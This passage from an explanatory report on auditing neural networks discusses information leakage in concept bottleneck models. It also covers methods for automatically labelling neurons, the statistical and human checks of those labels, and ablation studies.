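If any score above 0.5 counts as irregular, the network gets the finding right for all 400 patients. Someone who knew only the true margin could be right at most 70 percent of the time, by diagnosing cancer in every patient with an irregular one. But the second stage can set its cut-off at 0.7 and diagnose cancer only in the first group, which makes it right 80 percent of the time. The extra ten points come entirely from information about the hospital. The network wrongly clears all 30 patients at the local clinic who have both an irregular margin and cancer.

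A doctor looks at one of these mammograms, agrees that the margin is irregular and changes the score from 0.62 to 1. The diagnosis switches to cancer, although the doctor has only confirmed the network's finding. If doctors did this for every patient, accuracy would fall from 80 to 70 percent.

### Experiments that exposed leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the knee X-rays again, but built models with only one finding each. When the second stage received the true value of that finding, its error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Joint models, which used their own predicted value, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as that of a joint model with all ten findings. A prediction of one finding can't be that much more useful than its true value unless the prediction contains other information.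 The error of independent models was within 0.06 of the error with the true value.

The scores for findings can carry extra information even in sequential training, where the first stage never sees the right answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two findings, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. Both findings were therefore always false, which should have made them useless, but the model was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score for "is a four" depends on how much an image resembles a four, and this differs enough between the other digits to help separate odd from even.

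Leakage gets worse when the list of findings is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the right answer depended on three facts, but the model had findings for only two. The true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875, while the jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding the third fact in the scores for the other two.

The same thing could happen in medicine. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The choice of treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the findings pathologists take from a biopsy. Training could lead the network to encode this information in its score for tumour grade, and a doctor who corrected the grade would then also change any information about spread stored there.

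Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on simple computer-generated images, and both predicted every finding and every answer correctly. When they supplied the true findings, one model kept its accuracy, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below what those findings allowed.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round each finding to yes or no before the second stage receives it. In the mammogram example, 0.93 and 0.62 both become 1, so the scores no longer identify the hospital and accuracy drops to 70 percent. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose findings contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell, as it should have, to about 50 percent with rounded ones.

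Rounding findings to yes or no may not remove all leakage. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no findings captured more about the images than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues treat models with rounded findings and independent training as free of leakage by definition, and measured close to zero leakage in them. An auditor should therefore ask for both rounding and independent training.

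Blocking leakage can substantially reduce accuracy when the list of findings is short. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that identified birds using 22 named attributes. An independently trained model that used only these attributes was right 47.6 percent of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units was right 73.3 percent of the time.

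Those unnamed units are a side channel, a route from the image to the decision that bypasses the findings. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections. If a doctor deletes a bone spur from the findings, the side channel may still respond to the spur in the image. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise concludes that side channels regain accuracy but make the network harder to interpret and correct.

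Espinosa Zarlenga replies that most real lists are incomplete, so a ban on leakage would leave models too inaccurate to use, and proposes a training penalty for wrong decisions made when all the named findings are correct. With this penalty, the model with 500 unnamed units improved when it received true attributes. It also relied on much the same attributes as the model without a side channel. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

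This is good evidence that a side channel doesn't have to ruin corrections, but an auditor still wouldn't know what the 500 units respond to. One of them could respond to which hospital a case came from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations would be partial but argues that they are still useful. A doctor who can check the diagnosis in other ways might agree. A US lender could not rely on this argument, because an adverse action notice must not leave out a principal reason.

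Developers can also add findings to the list. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied 1,953 intensive-care patients, some of whom had acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. Their first model used findings from structured records, such as organ-failure scores. They then had a language model read the clinical notes and answer yes-or-no questions about pneumonia, heart failure and other conditions. Adding these answers improved performance by 8 to 10 percent.

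The researchers expected less leakage from the notes because doctors had written them independently of the study's labels. But the expert who assigned the labels had also read the notes. One of the added findings was the language model's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. Including this finding may improve accuracy, but it doesn't explain the diagnosis because it only restates it.

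Measuring leakage costs no accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues propose this score for each finding:

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the right answer, and I is how much knowing a finding reduces it. In the mammogram example, the true margin removes 12.8 percent of the uncertainty about cancer and the predicted score removes 30.5 percent, so the leakage is about 0.18. On a set of skin-lesion images with 18 findings, models with higher average leakage scores tended to lose more accuracy when they received true findings, but the correlation was only 0.49. The leakage score can help a developer choose between two models, but a regulator would still have to decide how much leakage is too much.

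### When someone corrects the findings

In recent medical studies, the benefit of corrections varied widely. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong findings with true ones raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.011 for breast masses. As in the knee study, a program made the corrections, and it had advance information about which findings were wrong.

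Partial corrections can also do harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that judges how a brain tumour is responding to treatment. When a program corrected more than two randomly chosen findings, the results were worse than with no corrections. The findings depend on each other, so correcting a tumour's size but not its percentage growth gives the second stage contradictory findings.

Some developers now train models specifically to reduce this harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, point out that a model can achieve low harm by hardly responding to corrections. They separate two quantities:

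error after correction = error before + harm − useful gain

In breast ultrasound, Lai and colleagues found that training on the worst correction instead of the average one reduced harm but reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons. Suppose corrections to one model cause 2 points of harm and 10 of gain, and corrections to another cause 1 point of harm and 4 of gain. The second has half the harm, but its error falls by only 3 points instead of 8. A hospital should therefore ask a seller for both the harm and the gain figures.

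All these results depend on somebody finding the errors. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 members of the public on spotting fraudulent emails and telling two species of sparrow apart. About a third of those who could correct the findings never did. In the sparrow task, participants changed 33 percent of the wrong findings and 5 percent of the right ones. They correctly identified 88 percent of the birds for which they changed a finding, compared with 79 percent of the others. In the email task, where findings such as "time pressure" were more subjective, they changed 22 percent of the wrong findings and gained no accuracy. Doctors may well do better, but a simulation in which every error examined is fixed gives only an upper limit on the benefit to expect in practice.

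### Set concepts for insurance claims

Kenny and Shah (2024) applied a similar design to text in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*. An insurer deciding who caused a car accident may consider whether a driver ran a red light, but not the driver's nationality. Nobody can tell which of these an ordinary language model relies on, so they built a model that had to base its decision on eight concepts set by an expert.

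The model classifies an accident report in four steps:

1. It splits the report into sentences and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. It compares every sentence with a prototype of each concept, which is the average of sentences that people had labelled with that concept.
3. Each concept gets the score of its most similar sentence.
4. The model multiplies the scores by weights to decide whether the insured driver is liable, partly liable or not liable.

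The expert fixed the sign of every weight, so training could change only its size. For example, the concept "insured vehicle liable" had to count towards liability. This resembles the monotonic constraint in credit scoring, but applies to concepts instead of inputs.

Accuracy fell from 68.68 to 60.75 percent on the insurer's data and from 84.16 to 77.41 percent on a public set of beer reviews. The average loss was 7.34 points. Kenny and Shah attribute the loss to the regulatory constraint, but their other results suggest this is only part of the reason. A version that also read each sentence in isolation, but without any set concepts, reached 63.29 percent on the insurance data, so about two-thirds of the loss there occurred without the concepts.

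Letting the model read each sentence in context raised accuracy to 66.28 percent with the set concepts still in place. But its top-scoring concept matched the human label only 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.9 percent for the version that read sentences one by one. Kenny and Shah note that the two firms that labelled the sentences agreed only 61.2 percent of the time, which they regard as the most any model could achieve. This is a fair defence of the model, but it would not help a claimant, since even the sentence-by-sentence version put the wrong concept first more than half the time.

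The choice of concepts is a more basic problem. Four of the eight concepts state whether one of the vehicles is liable, which is nearly the decision itself. Kenny and Shah chose broad concepts such as "insured vehicle liable", rather than specific ones such as "ran a red light", so that the model would generalise. A driver who asks why the insurer found them liable needs the specific reason.

Eight of the insurer's claims adjusters tried the system in a pilot. They took an average of 110 seconds per report with it and 123 without, a difference well within the margin of error for such a small group. The statistically significant result that was reported compares adjusters who became faster with those who became slower. It means little, because sorting people by their results guarantees a difference between the groups.

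### What a regulator could check

A regulator can check the developer's code to see whether a bottleneck model has a side channel, whether it rounds its findings and how its two stages were trained. If experts have recorded the true findings for a set of cases, the regulator can also run the second stage on both the predicted findings and the true ones. If accuracy drops with the true findings, the predicted scores contain information beyond the named findings. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can pass this test and still leak such information.

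*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a second test that could catch some of those models. The developer gives each training image the findings from another image, chosen by shuffling, and retrains the model. The findings are now unrelated to the images, so a model that bases its decisions on them should do no better than chance. One widely used type of model that generates its own list of findings leaked strongly, because its second stage got the answer from small differences in the scores.

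Passing both tests would support the claim that the decision rests on the named findings, but it would not explain how the network arrived at them, because the first stage is still an ordinary neural network. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the finding "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, whether the stages were trained independently or jointly. They suspect that the mapping methods are partly responsible. But a network could also recognise the species first and infer the wing pattern from that. The finding would then be correct, but a user would naturally assume, wrongly, that the network had read it from the wing.

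A finding can also help a model predict a disease without causing the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help predict arthritis even if it did not cause arthritis. It can therefore be true that the model would have given a lower grade without the swelling, but this can be useless as advice about treatment.

A finding that is accurate in one hospital may be inaccurate in another. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a breast-cancer model on 529 mammograms from two outside sources. The model classified the margins of masses less accurately there than on its original data, while its accuracy in predicting cancer fell less. A hospital that monitored only the diagnoses could miss that the findings behind them had become less reliable, so it should also check a sample of the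 findings against its own radiologists' readings.

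## Naming a neuron and checking that the name is true

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names first, and training fits the units to them. An ordinary trained network has no such list, so an analyst or a program has to look at what each neuron responds to and propose a label. Programs can now label thousands of neurons at a time. Their labels usually sound sensible, but many fit poorly when researchers test them against the neurons' behaviour.

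### How a program chooses a label

Most methods start by running a large collection of images, called the probing set, through the network and recording the neuron's activation for each one. If the images with the highest activations all show dogs, "dog" is the obvious candidate for the neuron's name.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, describe Network Dissection (2017) as perhaps the first program to find the words automatically. It uses images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. The program keeps only the neuron's strongest activations, finds the parts of the image that produced them, and measures how well this area overlaps with each concept:

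IoU (intersection over union) = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

Suppose a neuron is strongly active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 80 pixels, and the two areas share 60 pixels. Together they cover 120 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label. The program can only choose from the roughly 1,200 concepts that somebody has marked.

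CLIP-Dissect (2023) avoids the marking by using CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide its work into three steps:

1. Run every probing image through both the network and CLIP.
2. For each concept on a list, compare CLIP's scores across the images with the neuron's activations.
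3. Choose the concept whose scores are most similar to the activations.

A list of candidate labels can be as long as 20,000 English words and still lack the right description. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose new concepts and an image generator to draw them, then keep the concept whose images activate the neuron most. For one neuron, the program started with "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a newly proposed label beat those on the starting list for 25 percent of neurons.

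### Why the top images mislead

The images that activate a neuron most may have several things in common, and the neuron does not always respond to the most noticeable one. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If many of the cartons have cats in them, a program may label the neuron "cat". Several programs labelled another neuron "spider" because nearly all its top images contained a spider. "Spider web" was the better label, because the image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider, and pictures of spiders did not activate the neuron strongly.

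An extension of SemanticLens pairs each top image with a similar one that gives a below-average activation. If pictures of cats without cartons leave the neuron inactive, "cat" can't be the right label. The program subtracts what the two images have in common before it chooses a label, but it can subtract too much. For one neuron that responded to elephants, the paired images showed other animals from the same habitat, so the program removed everything to do with animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant.

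Bouanani and colleagues also tried the method on a network for detecting skin cancer. Several programs labelled one neuron "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photograph was taken. The paired images were also close-ups of this type, so that label could not distinguish the top images from them. The new program labelled the neuron "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes the patient. An auditor would judge the network very differently depending on which label was true. Even so, labels from the best version of the method had an average correlation of only about 0.25 with the activations of the 64 neurons tested, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

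The images that activate a neuron most also show little about the rest of its behaviour. Twenty images are 0.04 percent of a probing set of 50,000, and moderate activations can affect decisions too. A network's owner can also mislead an auditor by manipulating which images rank highest.

### When one phrase is not enough

A polysemantic neuron is harder to name because no single phrase describes it. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest treating it as responding to one concept *or* another. A label that names only one of these concepts is too narrow, even if the neuron responds to every image the label describes.

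For the invented lender's neuron that responded both to certain postcodes and to irregular income, the label "irregular income" would hide the postcodes.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked for separate concepts in individual neurons of three language models. For each neuron, their program lists everything that the passages activating it most have in common, splits the list into single conditions and groups the similar ones. It found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 groups per neuron, depending on the model and the layer. Another way of grouping would give different numbers, but these are a strong reason to be wary of one-phrase labels for neurons in language models.

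In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) instead split a language-model neuron's weights into directions that each favour a small set of related words. They describe each direction and then combine the descriptions. In head-to-head comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.

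The individual descriptions were less reliable. To test them, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write text that matched each description and text that did not. A description passed if the matching text activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46 and 71 percent of the descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17 to 25 percent of random descriptions.

For image networks, a program called Linear Explanations writes labels as weighted lists, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues compared short and long labels for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In an automated test, using an average of 4.4 concepts instead of one raised the correlation with the neuron's activations from 0.18 to 0.29. Longer labels are more accurate, but they are harder to read, and somebody has to check every concept in them.

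### A measure that a wrong label can fail

Labelling studies use many scores, and a bad label can rate highly on some of them. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary pet neuron activates only for the dogs and the cat. The IoU here counts whole images instead of pixels.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
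|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets a perfect score if we check only the images that activate the neuron, as studies commonly do when they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. If we check only images that fit the label, "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels.

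Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of the measures that score how well a label fits a neuron. Both start with a label that fits well and a record of which images it applies to. The missing-labels test deletes about half of those images from the record, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until the record is about twice as long, which makes the label too broad. Either change should lower a reliable measure's score. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons, both among real neurons and among simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly.

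Five of the 18 measures passed:

- Pearson correlation, which compares how activations and the presence of the concept vary together across all images
- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but does not first subtract the averages
- the F1 score, which combines the two shares in the table into one number
- IoU
- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots those two shares against each other.

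Passing is only a minimum requirement for a good measure. In a separate test on neurons whose roles were already known, correlation best distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones. Cosine similarity came second, but its score can shift with a neuron's average activation.

Most of the other measures failed because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron activates for 10 images out of 10,000. A label that fits only those 10 images has an accuracy of 100 percent. A label that also fits 10 unrelated images is wrong half the time it applies, but its accuracy is still 99.9 percent, the same as that of a label that fits no image at all.

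Even a good measure can fail when it is calculated on the wrong images. To save money, some studies use a sample of half top-activating images and half random ones. Correlation failed the extra-labels test on this type of sample.

Labelling studies often report AUC, which also failed. It is usually the probability that an image of the labelled concept activates the neuron more than an image without it does. In an invented example, a neuron responds equally to every dog and to nothing else. Out of 10,000 images, 1,000 show dogs, and 50 of those dogs are poodles. The label "poodle" gets an AUC of 0.95, although it misses 95 percent of the images that activate the neuron. Its correlation with the neuron's activation is 0.21.

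The published results show a similar gap. The labels in *LINE* have an average AUC of 0.95 but an average correlation of only about 0.05. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity tests, so they also report the correlation. They estimate the presence of each concept with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and its mistakes may partly explain the low correlation. Still, someone who read only the AUC would think these labels were nearly perfect.

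### Testing a label on made-to-order images

A label chosen from a set of images is a hypothesis about other images, so it can be tested by generating new ones. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make pictures of each label, then runs them through the network. A picture counts as a success if it activates the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the real probing images do. In one example, a program proposed two labels for the same neuron from the images that activated it most. Pictures of "curly dense coat" succeeded 98 percent of the time, while pictures of "small round beards" succeeded only 26 percent of the time.

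For ResNet-50, labels from six earlier methods had average success rates of about 45 to 58 percent. The labels that Ji and colleagues verified reached 86 percent. Their program, known as SIEVE, works as follows:

1. **Select.** Keep only neurons whose high activations stand out clearly from their typical ones, and take the top 20 images for each.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop each image to the part that activates the neuron most, group similar crops, and use CLIP to choose two labels for each group.
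3. **Verify.** Generate pictures from every label, measure the success rate, and discard labels with a rate below the average.

The 86 percent is the average for the labels that remain after step 3, so the same test selects and grades the labels. Suppose four labels have success rates of 20, 60, 80 and 100 percent, for an average of 65 percent. Discarding the two below that average raises it to 90 percent without improving any label.

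Without the verification step, SIEVE averaged 73 percent. That is the better figure to compare with 58 percent, although leaving out neurons with no clear preference still raises it. The study is therefore good evidence for discarding labels that fail a test, but weaker evidence that the program writes better labels. An auditor should also ask how many neurons were left unlabeled, since the decision may depend on them.

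Generated pictures can show that a label is wrong but not that it is complete. If the invented dog neuron were labelled "poodle", pictures of poodles would activate it every time, even though it also responds to other dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that such tests favour labels that are too specific, because they do not reveal what else activates the neuron. An auditor should combine these tests with a correlation calculated on real images.

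The test's result also depends on the image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues found their labels with the same generator that the benchmark used to grade them. When they found labels with a different one, the grades fell, although an evaluation on real images showed no difference. SIEVE's success rate was 84 percent on ordinary scenes but 75 percent for a network trained on satellite photographs, where the generated pictures looked little like the real ones. For X-rays or skin lesions, there may be no suitable generator. Bouanani and colleagues had none for their skin-cancer network and had to rely on correlation alone.

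Another way to test a label is to remove the labelled object from a real image. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to erase a volcano from one scene and a steam train from another, and the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. This test is more convincing than generating new pictures because the rest of the scene stays nearly the same. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added visible flaws, which made it unclear whether the label or the edit was wrong. In medicine, a specialist would have to inspect each edited scan before an auditor could rely on this test.

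### How many images are enough

A score calculated on a sample of images can differ from the score the label would get on all the images the network might see. Yan and colleagues work out how large this error can be. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits a human concept, and labelling searches for a concept that fits part of a network. This lets them apply the standard mathematics of sampling error:

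maximum error = √( ln(2k/δ) ÷ 2n )

Here k is the number of concepts on the list, n is the number of images that count towards the score, and δ is the accepted risk that the error is larger than this bound. The number of concepts matters because a program that tries thousands of labels will find some that fit the sample by luck.

With 3,000 concepts and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2k/δ) is ln(120,000), or about 11.7. All the images count towards accuracy, so with 10,000 images:

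√(11.7 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.024

Accuracy is one of the measures that failed the sanity tests, and a label that fits no image can score 99.9 percent on it. Estimating accuracy with an error of only 0.024 is therefore of little use.

The two shares in the pets table are more informative, but only some of the images count towards each. For the share of activating images that fit the label, n is the number of images that activate the neuron. For the share of fitting images that activate it, n is the number that fit the label. If there are only 50 such images:

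√(11.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.34

A measured share of 0.8 could then mean a true share anywhere from 0.46 to 1. The error can be larger when the program chooses between labels, because it may overrate one and underrate another. With 50 activating images, the label it picks could have a true share up to 0.68 below that of the best label on the list. These are worst-case limits and typical errors are smaller, but an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether a particular error is typical or close to the limit.

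In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of activating images that fit the label and "precision" for the share of fitting images that activate the neuron. Yan and colleagues reverse the two terms, although the same three people wrote both papers. When comparing the papers, it is safer to write out what each share means.

Rare concepts require very large probing sets. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, finding 50 examples takes about 50,000 images. An auditor can reduce the number of images needed by fixing one label in advance and testing it on new images, rather than having a program choose from 3,000 concepts. This reduces k, the number of candidate concepts, from 3,000 to 1, and the maximum error with 50 relevant images falls from 0.34 to 0.19. Reducing the maximum error to 0.1 takes about 185 relevant images instead of about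 585.

The formula assumes the images are a random sample of the ones the network will see. If a hospital tests a label on scans from another hospital, a larger sample won't correct for differences between the two hospitals' scans.

### Whether the same label comes back

The choice of images can change a neuron's label as well as the label's score. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 with sets of between 100 and 50,000 images. Depending on the size of the set, it labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles".

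They measure this instability with a bootstrap. The program draws images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. It then chooses a label and repeats the process, for example 100 times. The table gives the average results for three image networks.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: how often the commonest label appeared | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | Network Dissection: how often the commonest label appeared | Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
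|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

Network Dissection was very stable on one network and very unstable on another, so a labelling method that does well on one system may not do well on the next. Checking stability also takes little extra computing time. In one experiment with CLIP-Dissect, 100 repeats added only about 30 percent to the running time, because the program ran the images through the network only once.

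Yan and colleagues suggest reporting all the labels that recur, not just the most common one. They prove that this set includes the right label with at least a certain probability, if the right label is on the original list and fits clearly better than the others. Those conditions may not hold for a neuron that is polysemantic or whose concept is missing from the list.

A stable label can still be false. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray network with a neuron that is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to markings used by a particular hospital. If every scan with an opacity in the probing set also has the markings, the same will be true of every sample drawn from that set, and the neuron could be labelled "lung opacity" 100 times out of 100.

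### What human raters found

People can judge whether a concept is present in an image without relying on CLIP or an image generator, but Oikarinen and colleagues estimate in the crowdsourcing study that having three people check one label against all 50,000 images in a standard probing set would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing two people only 90 images. They chose mostly images likely to affect the correlation, then corrected the result for this selection.

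The other difficulty was that raters made mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", the paid raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore combined the raters' answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in each image.

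The researchers spent $720 on ratings of 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, covering five labelling methods and two image networks. Linear Explanations, limited to one concept per neuron, did best. Its labels had an average correlation with the neurons' activations between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on the network and on how the researchers combined the ratings. A label with a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rater errors may have lowered the scores, and some labels were better than the average. But a correlation this low is a good reason to check automatic labels one by one before accepting them.

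Newer methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers think this is partly because these methods describe only the highest activations and their labels vary more in quality. They also note that crowdsourced raters lack specialist knowledge. Judging a label such as "longitudinal nail streaks" would probably require dermatologists, who would cost far more than $0.72 a label.

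### Neurons as reasons for and against

All these checks start from a label and test how well it fits the neuron. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead calculate how strongly a neuron counts for or against any statement about the input, such as "this image shows a 3". They borrow the idea from philosophy that a reason for a statement is something that makes the statement more probable.

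The calculation uses a sample of inputs and the neuron's activation for each one. The list of activations is the neuron's "reasons vector". All inputs usually start with equal probability. The method multiplies each input's probability by e raised to the power of its activation, so inputs with high activations gain weight. It then compares the odds of the statement before and after:

strength = ½ × ln(odds after ÷ odds before)

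Suppose the neuron has activations of 2 and 1 on two images of a 3, and 0 on each of two images of other digits. The odds of a 3 start at 1. Weighting each image by e raised to its activation changes the odds to (e² + e¹) ÷ (e⁰ + e⁰) = (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.05, so the strength is ½ × ln(5.05) ≈ 0.81. A negative strength would mean that the neuron counts against the statement.

The method suits polysemantic neurons because one neuron can have a positive strength for several unrelated statements. An auditor could calculate and report the invented credit neuron's strength for "irregular income" and for each postcode. But somebody has to think of testing the postcodes, so the risk of a missing concept remains.

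Hornischer and Leitgeb tried it on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. As expected, each output neuron counted strongly for its own digit and against the others. They then took the 20 hidden neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network's answer changed every time. Making the network give one particular wrong answer worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits. Because they changed all 20 neurons at once, these results support the ranking of the neurons as a group, not the strength of any single one.

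Hornischer and Leitgeb also used the idea to train networks that predict income from census data for Alabama. Training penalised any difference between the sexes in how strongly the output neuron counted for a prediction of high income. With a threshold of $25,000, this reduced the difference without hurting performance. With a threshold of $50,000, an ordinary network already had no such difference, though the network trained with the penalty did better on another measure of fairness. They say they aimed for breadth and that larger models and harder tasks still need testing.

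One weakness of the strengths for an audit is that they depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling the activations in the example raises the strength from 0.81 to 1.72. In many networks, an engineer could double a neuron's activations and halve its outgoing weights without changing any decisions, so a higher strength doesn't always mean a more important neuron.

A strength also does not separate a concept from whatever accompanies it. If the same person wrote every 3 in the sample, the neuron would support "this is a 3" and "this person wrote it" equally. "Reason" in this theory therefore means statistical support, and a lender needs to show much more than that when it tells an applicant why it refused them.

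### A checklist for accepting a label

There is no agreed minimum score for a label, so an auditor should set one before testing, and a higher one if the label will appear in a refusal letter or a medical report. The auditor can then work through these steps for each neuron:

1. Write the label as a prediction of which inputs will activate the neuron and which will not. If the neuron responds to several things, list them all.
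2. Test the label on new inputs from the population the system will serve, and not on the ones that suggested it.
3. Calculate the correlation, or another measure that passed both sanity tests, over the whole range of activations. Do not accept AUC, accuracy or a match with the top examples by itself.
4. State how many inputs activate the neuron, how many fit the label, and the margin of error that follows.
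5. Include near misses, such as cartons without cats and cats without cartons.
6. Add or remove the labelled feature and measure the change in activation. Have a specialist confirm that the altered inputs are realistic.
7. Repeat the labelling on at least 100 resampled sets and report every label that keeps coming back.
8. If the label fails, record the neuron as unlabelled and keep it in the audit.

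## Testing whether the named neurons carry the decision

A neuron's label can pass every check in the previous section without explaining a decision, because the network might have made the same decision without that neuron. Ablation tests for this but, as Ji and colleagues point out, it can't replace the label checks. It shows which neurons a network relies on, but not whether their labels are true.

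### The dispute over single neurons

In the simplest form of ablation, researchers set a neuron's activation to zero for every input, leave the rest of the network unchanged and count the extra mistakes the network makes. In 2018, researchers disagreed about how to interpret these counts for neurons with recognisable roles.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score based on its average activation for each class of image:

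selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average over the other classes)

A unit that activates for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. The researchers then switched off units one at a time. In a small network for reading digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage this caused (0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, switching off the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428). If that held generally, the easiest neurons to label would be a poor guide to how a network decides.

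Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points.

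Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy on the class it affected most. Picking the worst of 365 classes makes a large loss more likely by chance, but the losses fell on the classes that the units' roles predicted. An auditor should likewise check the effect on each group of people, because a neuron that decides the outcome for a small group of applicants may hardly affect the overall accuracy of a lender's model.

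Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from another network for the same 365 types of place. They ranked the 512 units in one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts, using the training images, and then measured the effects on different images. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Larger removals gave these results:

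| Units kept | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. This is good evidence that a small group of units can carry one type of decision, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are accurate, since the network's "airplane" unit had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. The results are averages over many pictures, so they don't show which units determined the network's decision on any particular picture.

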